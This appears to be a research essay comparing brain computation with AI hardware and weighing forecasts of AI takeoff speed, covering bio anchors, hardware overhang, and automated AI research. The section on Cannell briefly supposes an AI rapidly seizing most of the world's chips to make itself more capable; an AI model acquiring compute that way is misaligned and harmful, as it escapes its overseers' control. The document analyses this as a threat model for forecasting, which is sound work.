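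In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky gives more general reasons to expect a mind to need less computation than a brain. He cites computers' fast serial steps and exact arithmetic, and argues that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence and that the brain uses about half a million times the theoretical minimum energy for its computation. The energy figure is weak evidence about how many operations a mind needs, because much of the brain's energy goes into pumping ions. His other reasons make it likely that a mind could use fewer operations than a brain, but they aren't enough to estimate how many fewer.

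Other forecasters expected AI to need far more computing power. Byrnes reports that 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3e17 FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. About 3,600 RTX 4090 graphics cards would provide that much.

### Memory may be the tighter limit

An RTX 4090 graphics card has 24 gigabytes of memory. If each of the brain's 1e14 synapses needs one byte, a copy of the brain would take up 100,000 gigabytes, over 4,000 times what the card can hold.

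Byrnes originally estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores the sort of facts and grammar that a language model learns. GPT-3 might compress to 100 gigabytes, and he guessed that it held 100 times as much of this material as any person. That gives 1 gigabyte for a tenth of the cortex and 10 gigabytes for all of it. Storing 100 bits a second for 25 years produces the same total.

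In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, which would take about 3 gigabytes as compressed text and perhaps much more. Byrnes also conceded that he had confused the information a brain ends up using with the storage it needs to learn. A large network with spare capacity learns better than a small one, even if what it learns would later fit into the small one.

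A hundred gigabytes is four times what the card holds. Byrnes still kept his 75% estimate, because he had already allowed for errors of this size and expects programmers to find ways to work around the memory shortage.

One commenter on his post raised the harder problem that graphics chips handle brain-like networks badly. These chips reach full speed only when multiplying large, dense grids of numbers. Most possible connections in the cortex don't exist, so at least nine-tenths of a dense grid would be zeros. Including the zeros turns 1e14 synapses into 1e15 grid entries, and updating them all 100 times a second takes 1e17 FLOP/s, or about 1,200 cards. If the chips skip the zeros, they spend their time fetching weights instead. The commenter estimated that this would require reading 1e14 bytes a second, which takes 100 cards.

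Byrnes replied that an AI needn't copy the brain's wiring, because dense networks already seem to do at least as much thinking per operation as the brain does. He estimated that the language areas of the cortex use 3e12 FLOP for a "thought" lasting 0.3 seconds, while GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOP to process a token and learn from it. The commenter put GPT-3's figure nearer 8e11 and considered the two about equal, given the uncertainty. Neither could measure whether a "thought" and a token involve comparable amounts of thinking.

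Current language models suggest that memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 2.6e12 FLOP/s to write 100 tokens a second, only 3% of what an RTX 4090 can do. But its 284 billion parameters take up about 142 gigabytes at four bits each, so it needs the memory of six cards.

Unlike a gaming PC with one user, a data centre can run many copies of a model at once and use each weight it fetches for all of them, so it does less fetching per copy. It would lose much of this advantage if every copy learned on the job, because their weights would then differ. Byrnes believes a true general intelligence would have to learn on the job.

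FLOP/s is a poor measure of how many AI systems the world's chips can run. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Scaling up from single abilities

To test whether general intelligence will be like the abilities machines have already matched, we can scale each machine's computation up to a whole brain. If a machine does the job of 2% of the brain, and the other 98% is equally easy to replace, replacing the whole brain would take 50 times as much computation as the machine uses. This calculation doesn't use the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s, but the estimated share of the brain that does each task could be wrong by a factor of ten.

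| Machine | FLOP/s | Task share | Scaled to a whole brain | RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft racing drone | 6e10 | 10% | 6e11 | 0.007 |
| Whisper Large, transcribing speech | 9e10 | 2% | 4.5e12 | 0.05 |
| GoogLeNet, labelling ten pictures a second | 3e10 | 0.3% | 1e13 | 0.1 |
| GR00T N1.5, handling objects | 5.4e12 | 10% | 5.4e13 | 0.7 |
| Large AI model, understanding scenes | 2.4e14 | 10% | 2.4e15 | 29 |

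Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument. One card would be enough if everything the brain does were as easy as labelling photographs, but general intelligence probably has more in common with understanding scenes. The last two machines in the table still perform much worse than people, and the one for understanding scenes already needs 29 cards.

Some intellectual work could need surprisingly little computation. In a 2018 interview that Byrnes quotes, Paul Christiano noted that chess once seemed to demand all of a person's intelligence, yet a program much smaller than an insect's brain can play it better than anyone. Human brains didn't evolve to do science either, and Christiano thought it conceivable that an AI only as smart as a crow, but designed for research, would outcompete people at it. However, a chess program can replace judgement with search because chess has fixed rules and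 a clear result, and much of science has neither.

According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced AI by a year or less on several standard tests. If this gap persists, a gaming PC could run a human-level AI about a year after one first runs in a data centre.

No model has clearly reached that level yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for employees. Byrnes's own biggest doubt is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation and will compensate with more hardware.

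### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used the brain's computation to forecast a date for "transformative" AI. She guessed that a model built with the methods of the time would need about 1e16 FLOP/s to run, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Such a model might have 3e14 parameters, and training it would take around 1e30 FLOP if each practice task lasted a second, or far more if the tasks were longer. She estimated when a developer could afford the training, assuming better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years.

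Cotra combined this with other starting points, including the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution. Astral Codex Ten reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eleni Shor then applied the result of her bee study to Cotra's model. Dividing the brain's computation by 1,000, with everything else unchanged, moved the median date from about 2050 to 2035. But Shor recommended moving it only to 2045, because she was very uncertain about her conclusions.

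The recounted ratio of 24 would have moved the date less than Shor's ratio of 1,000 did. Shor's ratio lowered the model's size from 1e16 to 1e12 FLOP/s, and that reduction of four orders of magnitude moved the date 15 years earlier. A ratio of 24 gives about 4e13 FLOP/s, a reduction of 2.4 orders of magnitude. If the change in date is proportional to the orders of magnitude removed, the median moves nine years earlier, to 2041.

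Yudkowsky rejected forecasting when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers' operations with the brain's. He argued that the date depends on how much hardware there is, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware they need at each level of knowledge, and that only the first can be plotted on a graph. Brains run on 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive in the year engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought comparing numbers of operations made no more sense, because an AI would use its operations so differently from a brain.

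Yudkowsky also thought the forecast underestimated how much new ideas would reduce the computation needed. If better algorithms only halve it every two to three years, a programmer using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with 8 to 16 times its computation. He found this implausible, since researchers in 2006 could barely train a network with a dozen layers. He mentioned dividing a network into experts as one technique that might reduce computation, and although he doubted it would succeed, DeepSeek's models now use it.

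Six years later, Cotra's date looks too late, but mostly for a reason unrelated to the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that she was close on spending and chip prices but expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 3. Together with growth in hardware, this made effective compute (computation adjusted for how well algorithms use it) grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the measured rates, Tom Davidson's updated version of her model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

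Training runs are only now becoming large enough to test the brain-based estimate. Training methods improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, so the 5e26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 were equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is an eighth of the 1e30 FLOP that Cotra's brain-based estimate gives for one-second tasks. With another year of growth at 10.7-fold, the equivalent compute would exceed 1e30 FLOP.

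*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that a forecast shouldn't get credit for a method that produced the wrong answer, and that averaging several guesses about something nobody understands doesn't make them reliable. In one of Cotra's guesses, worms did most of the computation being counted. The post also describes the recent use of extra computation for reasoning as the kind of new idea Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was closer on the date but offered few numbers anyone could check, while Cotra's model was explicit enough for others to find the mistake and correct it.

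### A sudden release or a steady one

A hardware overhang would have its most dramatic effect if new software suddenly made existing computers thousands of times more useful. Measured gains in software have usually come in smaller steps:

| What improved | Period | Time to halve | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation for Stockfish to reach a fixed strength | 2013–2021 | 19 months | 1.5-fold |
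| Computation to train an image classifier to AlexNet's score | 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Time to solve a set of planning problems on the same hardware | 1996–2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Computation to train leading AI models to a fixed level | since 2020 | 8 months | 3-fold |
| Price of a fixed score on AI tests | since 2023 | 3 months | 13-fold |

The image-classifier figure comes from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six networks until each matched AlexNet. The 2019 network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Cotra relied mainly on this result and then assumed slower progress, because she expected general abilities to be harder to optimise. According to Astral Codex Ten, the opposite happened, because matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with few savings left to find, while the most advanced AI still had plenty.

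*Measuring hardware overhang* found that better chess software reduced the computation needed by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The advantage was smaller on computers as slow as the 386, where no program could do very much. An overhang therefore has a limit, although nobody knows where it is for general intelligence.

The 13-fold figure comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which found the cheapest way to reach given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

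The price of AI can fall without any reduction in the number of operations it uses. Roodman and Bye say that AI is getting cheaper six times as fast as computing, which implies that computing becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year. Better software, lower profit margins and everything else would then account for the remaining fall of roughly 8.5-fold a year. The rate also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about 3-fold a year for one mathematics exam to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance.

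Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that developers can charge extra until competitors catch up. Prices fall very fast by the standards of other technologies, but at the average rate, a task that costs $1,000 when an AI first manages it still takes 2.7 years to come down to $1.

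Competition makes it hard for a large overhang to build up unnoticed. AI developers now buy chips as fast as they can, whereas under the 2018 definition people would divert computers from other work. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. When one of these companies finds a better algorithm, it can immediately use that algorithm on hardware that already runs AI.

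A new way to use existing models can still make them much more capable quickly. Around 2024, developers found that models could do much longer tasks if they used more computation to reason before answering. A more efficient way of learning, closer to the brain's, might have a larger effect, and we couldn't predict it from past rates of improvement.

### Enough to run, but not to train

For AI at today's level, there is clearly a hardware overhang in running models, because training a large model leaves its developer with enough chips to run a great many copies. If Grok 4's training took 100 days, the chips performed about 5.8e19 FLOP/s. Kimi K3 uses 2.1e13 FLOP/s at 100 tokens a second, so the same chips could run up to 2.8 million copies of it. With models that need less compute, the world's chips could soon run up to nearly 2 billion agents, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

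Training with current methods has no comparable overhang. One RTX 4090 would need about 190,000 years to perform the 5e26 FLOP that went into Grok 4. A method that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less computation. If the brain runs at Byrnes's 1e14 FLOP/s, a lifetime of about 32 years comes to 1e23 FLOP, which would take the same card 38 years. A thousand cards could do it in two weeks if they divided the work perfectly. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-like AI, also suggests about a thousand cards for training, but because of memory rather than computation.

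Developers could also make their training runs somewhat larger with the chips they have. If 90% of machine-learning computation in data centres goes to running models, according to the summary of Jeff Dean's interview, moving that share to training would multiply training computation by ten. That increase equals only about 17 months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year, and some of the added computation would be wasted in connecting chips in so many places.

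The amount of overhang affects whether delaying AI makes it safer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2023 that building AI sooner could lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be fewer spare chips for it to use. Byrnes replies that if one gaming PC is enough to run such an AI, the overhang already exists and building AI sooner won't prevent it. Even if only a few companies could afford to train the AI, he expects its weights to leak eventually, and other people could then modify it with far less computation than its training took.

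## What the comparisons imply about the speed of takeoff

The takeoff debate is mainly about how fast AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it. Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, defines "foom", the most extreme kind of fast takeoff, as a jump from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation within days or hours, an idea he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

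An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, while the world economy usually grows around 3%. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any economic change so far. It would still give people more warning than a fast one, because they would live for some years with AI that is visibly transforming the economy before anything much more powerful exists.

Two efficiency gaps between brains and machines make a fast takeoff easier to imagine. The first is in runtime compute, which determines how many copies of a human-level AI the world's chips could run as soon as one exists. Machines often need fewer operations than brains to perform a task, which suggests many copies. The second is in training compute, which gives a hint of how far better software could improve AI on the same chips. Grok 4's training took about 500 times as many operations as a human brain performs in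 a lifetime, so if the brain estimate is roughly right, much more efficient learning is possible.

### How many copies the chips could run

The number of copies is the chips' total FLOP/s divided by the FLOP/s that one AI needs. Cannell put the world's stock of high-end AI chips in 2023 at just under a million, each doing about 1e15 FLOP/s, for a total of about 1e21. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the stock grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 65-fold in three and a half years, to about 6.5e22 FLOP/s in late 2026. The middle column shows how many copies a single developer could run on the chips that trained Grok 4, assuming the training took 100 days.

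| FLOP/s for one human-level AI | Copies on Grok 4's training chips (5.8e19 FLOP/s) | Copies on the world's AI chips (6.5e22 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 5.8 million | 6.5 billion |
| 1e15 | 58,000 | 65 million |
| 1e17 | 580 | 650,000 |

The last column assumes peak speed and no other use for the chips, so the real numbers would be several times lower.

The leading developers each employ thousands of researchers at most. If a human-level AI needs 1e17 FLOP/s, one developer's training chips could run fewer copies than it has researchers. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the copies would greatly outnumber the researchers, and at 1e13 they would outnumber them by a factor of hundreds or more. The estimate of the brain's computation is too uncertain to rule out any of these cases.

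But growth in the number of chips makes up for an AI that needs more computation within a few years. At 3.3-fold a year, the stock of chips grows by a factor of 100 in just under four years. If the first human-level AI needs 1e17 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the large population of copies arrives about four years later, even if nobody improves the software.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number of copies from token counts instead of a comparison with the brain. OpenAI's chips can generate about 1e13 tokens a day, and AI models wrote about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that allowed up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million.

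That estimate corresponds to a very efficient AI. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 1e17 FLOP to process 500,000 tokens, or 3.5e12 FLOP/s over an eight-hour day. This is nearly 300 times less than the central estimate for a brain. Chan and colleagues assume that an expert-level AI researcher would cost no more to run than today's models, which is far from certain. If such an AI had to reason ten times as long, the 20 million would fall to 2 million.

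A large number of copies may also achieve less than we would expect from their number. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that in standard growth models, enough weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Copies of one model may also share blind spots, and they can duplicate each other's work.

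### How far software could improve

The research group Forethought has published the most explicit estimate of how much software could improve. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) conclude that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, though they call the work a rough research note.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
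|---|---|---|
| Learning over a human lifetime | 1e24 FLOP | Estimated: 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds |
| Training a future model, "GPT-6" | 1e29 FLOP | Assumed: as big a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2 |
| Value of one operation | Same in the model and the brain | Assumed |
| Distance to brain parity | 5 orders of magnitude | 1e29 ÷ 1e24 |
| Room beyond the brain | 4 to 12 orders | Guessed |
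| **Total** | **9 to 17, midpoint 13** | Sum |

The only inputs close to measurements are the training compute of earlier models and the synapse and spike counts behind the estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. Uncertainty in the brain estimate alone could change the 5 orders of magnitude to anywhere from 3 to 7.

The estimate's assumption about how much computation GPT-6's training would take already looks too high. OpenAI released a model with that name in September 2026, but Grok 4's training took 200 times less computation than the estimate assumes for GPT-6. If a model trained with 5e26 FLOP were as capable as a person, the distance to brain parity would be 2.7 orders of magnitude, and the midpoint of the total would fall to about 11.

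Most of the estimated room for efficiency gains lies beyond the brain's level, and this part of the estimate has the weakest support. Davidson and colleagues argue that people spend little of their lives on focused study, that they could learn from much better material, and that brains have to satisfy biological constraints that don't apply to computers. These are good reasons to expect some room, but they don't show how much. In a discussion of a related paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson called his estimates of the gains "especially speculative" and explained that he had asked various people to guess the size of each one, then had others review the answers.

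For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2's original training by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or slightly less than 3 orders of magnitude. At a threefold improvement each year, 13 orders of magnitude would take 27 years. The Forethought estimate therefore describes how far takeoff could go, while its speed would depend on how quickly human or AI researchers could find the improvements.

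### Byrnes's case for an abrupt arrival

Steven Byrnes thinks the decisive improvement will come all at once. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as one learning method repeated across the brain's outer layer. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, yet people with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and computers. He concludes that a much better learning method exists and that someone will eventually find it.

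He expects this method to need very little computing, possibly a thousandth of what leading language models used for training in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2e22, which ten H100 chips could perform in 23 days at peak speed. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, and no government could easily keep track of them all.

Byrnes expects a sudden takeoff because he thinks a brain-like AI would become useful only late in its development. A language model learns by imitating human text, so even an early one produces something people can use. A brain-like AI would have to develop its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, did by playing against itself. Most of the research would go into making such a system useful at all. After that, Byrnes thinks, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years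 of work, whereas *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, allows for millions.

He estimates that AI would take zero to two years to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence. His estimate doesn't depend on AI improving itself, although that could shorten the time further. People might also have little warning, because developers would have no reason to release a weak version when a few more weeks of work would make it far better.

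Byrnes expected language models to remain tools for researchers, like a good code editor, and not to become researchers themselves. This part of the argument now looks wrong. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completes by itself, with only broad human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. A better learning method could still exist, but language models may well help to find it, and AI would already have changed the world a good deal by the time it arrived.

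### The reply that useful gains come early

Christiano usually objects that if a valuable method were close to being found, someone would probably have found at least part of it already. Developers adopt a half-working method as soon as it gives them an advantage. An early system might learn less efficiently than a brain but make up for it by running faster, using more chips or sharing what its copies learn. By the time the efficient version existed, the inefficient ones would already be doing much of the same work.

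Byrnes concedes that big breakthroughs in profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they first became possible, though he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also argues that if speed, size and copying are all easy to add once the new method works, something else would have to hold back progress, and he can't think what it would be.

In the longest reply in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, a commenter expects that the first version of a brain-like method might use 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, and that improving the algorithms enough to remove this inefficiency would take a while. On this view, someone would automate large parts of AI research on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text to make it useful sooner.

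Chess and image recognition support this reply. Beating the world champion first took a supercomputer, and programmers later wrote software that might have done it on a 486. The computation needed to match AlexNet also fell over several years. In both cases, the first system to reach that level used a lot of computation. Byrnes would correctly answer that neither is an example of a general learner, but he also has no example of a general learner that needed little computation when it first appeared.

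A gradual process could still be quick. The same commenter estimates from AlphaGo Zero's progress that going from the level of a skilled human Go player to far beyond any human takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. Effective compute has recently grown 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, the increase would take about 1.4 to 2.4 years, which overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. But Go is much simpler than the world a general AI has to deal with, and the commenter expects slower gains elsewhere.

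### Cannell's case that the brain leaves little room

Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the best practical design, so an AI could not easily leap far beyond it. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) disputes Yudkowsky's claim that the brain uses far more energy than physics requires. Cannell makes a similar argument about software. He argues that evolution found much the same solution, a large network that learns to predict the world, in several separate lineages, and that AI researchers found it again. He therefore thinks it unlikely that there is an undiscovered method thousands of times better.

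If neither software nor chip design can improve suddenly, an AI can improve quickly only by taking over more of the existing chips. Cannell assumed that training a human-level AI takes between 1e24 and 1e26 FLOP and that each further level of ability takes ten times as much as the one before. He calculated that a week on all the high-end chips in the world in 2023, about 6e26 FLOP, would be enough for almost three more levels if human level takes 1e24 FLOP, but not enough for one if it takes 1e26.

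This limit has loosened since then. With 65 times as many FLOP/s, the same week allows about 1.8 more levels in either case, so even an AI that took 1e26 FLOP to train could rise by more than two levels. Cannell expected his figures to shift as chips improved. The other obstacles he described remain. The AI would have to get hold of nearly all the chips, and he guessed that only about a tenth were available to rent. It would also have to train efficiently across data centres around the world.

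Others accept that the brain is efficient but deny that this matters much. The commenter habryka wrote that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory". A skull limits a human brain to about 20 watts, but a data centre can draw millions of times as much power. Another commenter wrote that a bird may use less energy per mile than a jet, but the jet is faster and carries hundreds of people.

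Commenters also asked why people became so much more capable than other animals if brains are all roughly as efficient as they can be. Cannell estimates that humans had only about ten times as much computation for learning as other primates, because human brains are three times as large and take three times as long to mature. He attributes the rest of the difference to language, which let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and thinks this kind of change can happen only once. But copies of an AI can exchange information far faster than people can speak, so they may also gain from better communication.

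Several people in the discussion settled on a slower kind of "foom". One expected software to improve by one to three orders of magnitude before hardware became the limit, perhaps over 6 to 12 months. Cannell agreed with much of a similar scenario, in which a company builds AI researchers as good as its own staff and uses them to build better ones. His argument is therefore much stronger against a takeoff in days than against one in months.

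Results since 2023 also count against his estimate of how efficient current methods are. He predicted that human-level AI would need roughly as much training compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much, and models still fall well short of people at understanding scenes and learning on the job. If a brain learns these things with 1e24 FLOP, current methods are much less efficient than the brain, and closing that gap could speed up AI progress considerably even if no method can be more efficient than the brain.

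### AI that does AI research

By 2026, the debate about takeoff had moved from brains towards how much AI speeds up its own development, which is easier to observe. If AI could do all the research, making the software twice as efficient would give a developer twice as many automated researchers. The pace of progress would then depend on the returns to research, which economists write as r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to offset the extra effort needed to find the next, and slows down if r is below 1.

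Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. In two of the three, the range of uncertainty extends below 1. With average values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take:

**4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = about 17 months**

By then, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

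Nine doublings multiply efficiency by 512, or 2.7 orders of magnitude. This is a small part of Forethought's 13 orders of magnitude and almost the same as the 500-fold gap between Grok 4's training and a human lifetime. Matching the brain's learning efficiency might therefore provide enough room for a tenfold acceleration. This means the argument for a fast takeoff doesn't depend on guesses about how far software could surpass the brain.

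In this calculation, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can't become infinite within a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential. Developers can also improve an existing model without retraining it from the beginning, but nobody knows how much improvement this could produce.

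AI research isn't yet fully automated, and the feedback from better AI to faster research is still too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities using an index from Epoch AI. They calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

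In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, because the tasks that still need people would otherwise slow the research. It also has to do each task with less computation, or developers will have to spread the same chips across more tasks. The returns are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for the computation per task, and both have to exceed 1.

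Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The result depended mostly on how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run at a fixed level of ability. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains became self-sustaining, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Compute ratios could matter most here. If people perform research about as efficiently as possible, gains in the efficiency of automated researchers may soon run out, but if research is more like labelling photographs, large gains could remain.

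#### Whether experiments need more chips

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that researchers use for experiments, and the supply of those chips could be the main limit. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A million automated researchers might therefore lack the chips to test their ideas.

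*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. It examines how four AI companies changed their balance of staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, as chips became cheaper relative to wages. The measure it estimates is near zero if each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing, and above 1 if companies can easily substitute between researchers and computing.

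Their first calculation gave 2.58, which would allow a software-only explosion. In their second, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models and got about zero, which would almost certainly prevent one. They had only 27 observations and no records of how much computing went to research, so they assumed it was always a third of what went to training. If that ratio changed over the years, both results could be wrong.

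*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives the sceptics some support. It attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. The benefits of both changes grow with the size of the training run. If future gains are similar, better software will achieve much less on a fixed stock of chips than it did while the stock was growing. However, researchers already predict some results for large models from very small experiments, and AI might become better at this than people are.

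For now, a takeoff over months or a few years looks more plausible than one over days, which would require a method that nobody has demonstrated. The slower takeoff would require existing trends to continue without experiments coming to limit progress.

### What each side would have to show

Byrnes would have to show that a system can learn efficiently without first imitating human text, and that a small version improves very quickly once it works at all. This is hard to test in advance because he expects such a system to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. A practical learning program based on a correct theory of the cortex would be strong evidence for him. His case would be weaker if brain-like methods first became useful on very large clusters and then took years to run on much less hardware.

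If the gradualists are right, new methods should be profitable while they are still inefficient, and economic growth should rise well before any AI far exceeds people. Their main argument would fail if a small group went from a laboratory curiosity to an AI better than the best language models within a few months.

Cannell's view holds only if the most efficient learners level off at about the computation a brain uses in a lifetime. An AI that learned as much as an adult from 1e22 FLOP would refute him unless the brain does far less computation than he thinks. Even if he is right about this, he would have to explain why very large numbers of copies of a human-level AI couldn't produce a fast takeoff by themselves.

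Those who expect automated research to cause an explosion have to show that r stays above 1 when the number of chips doesn't grow. The historical estimates can't show this, because researchers and chips increased together. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing to research teams and compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would barely speed up progress, adding a million automated researchers might not speed it up much more.
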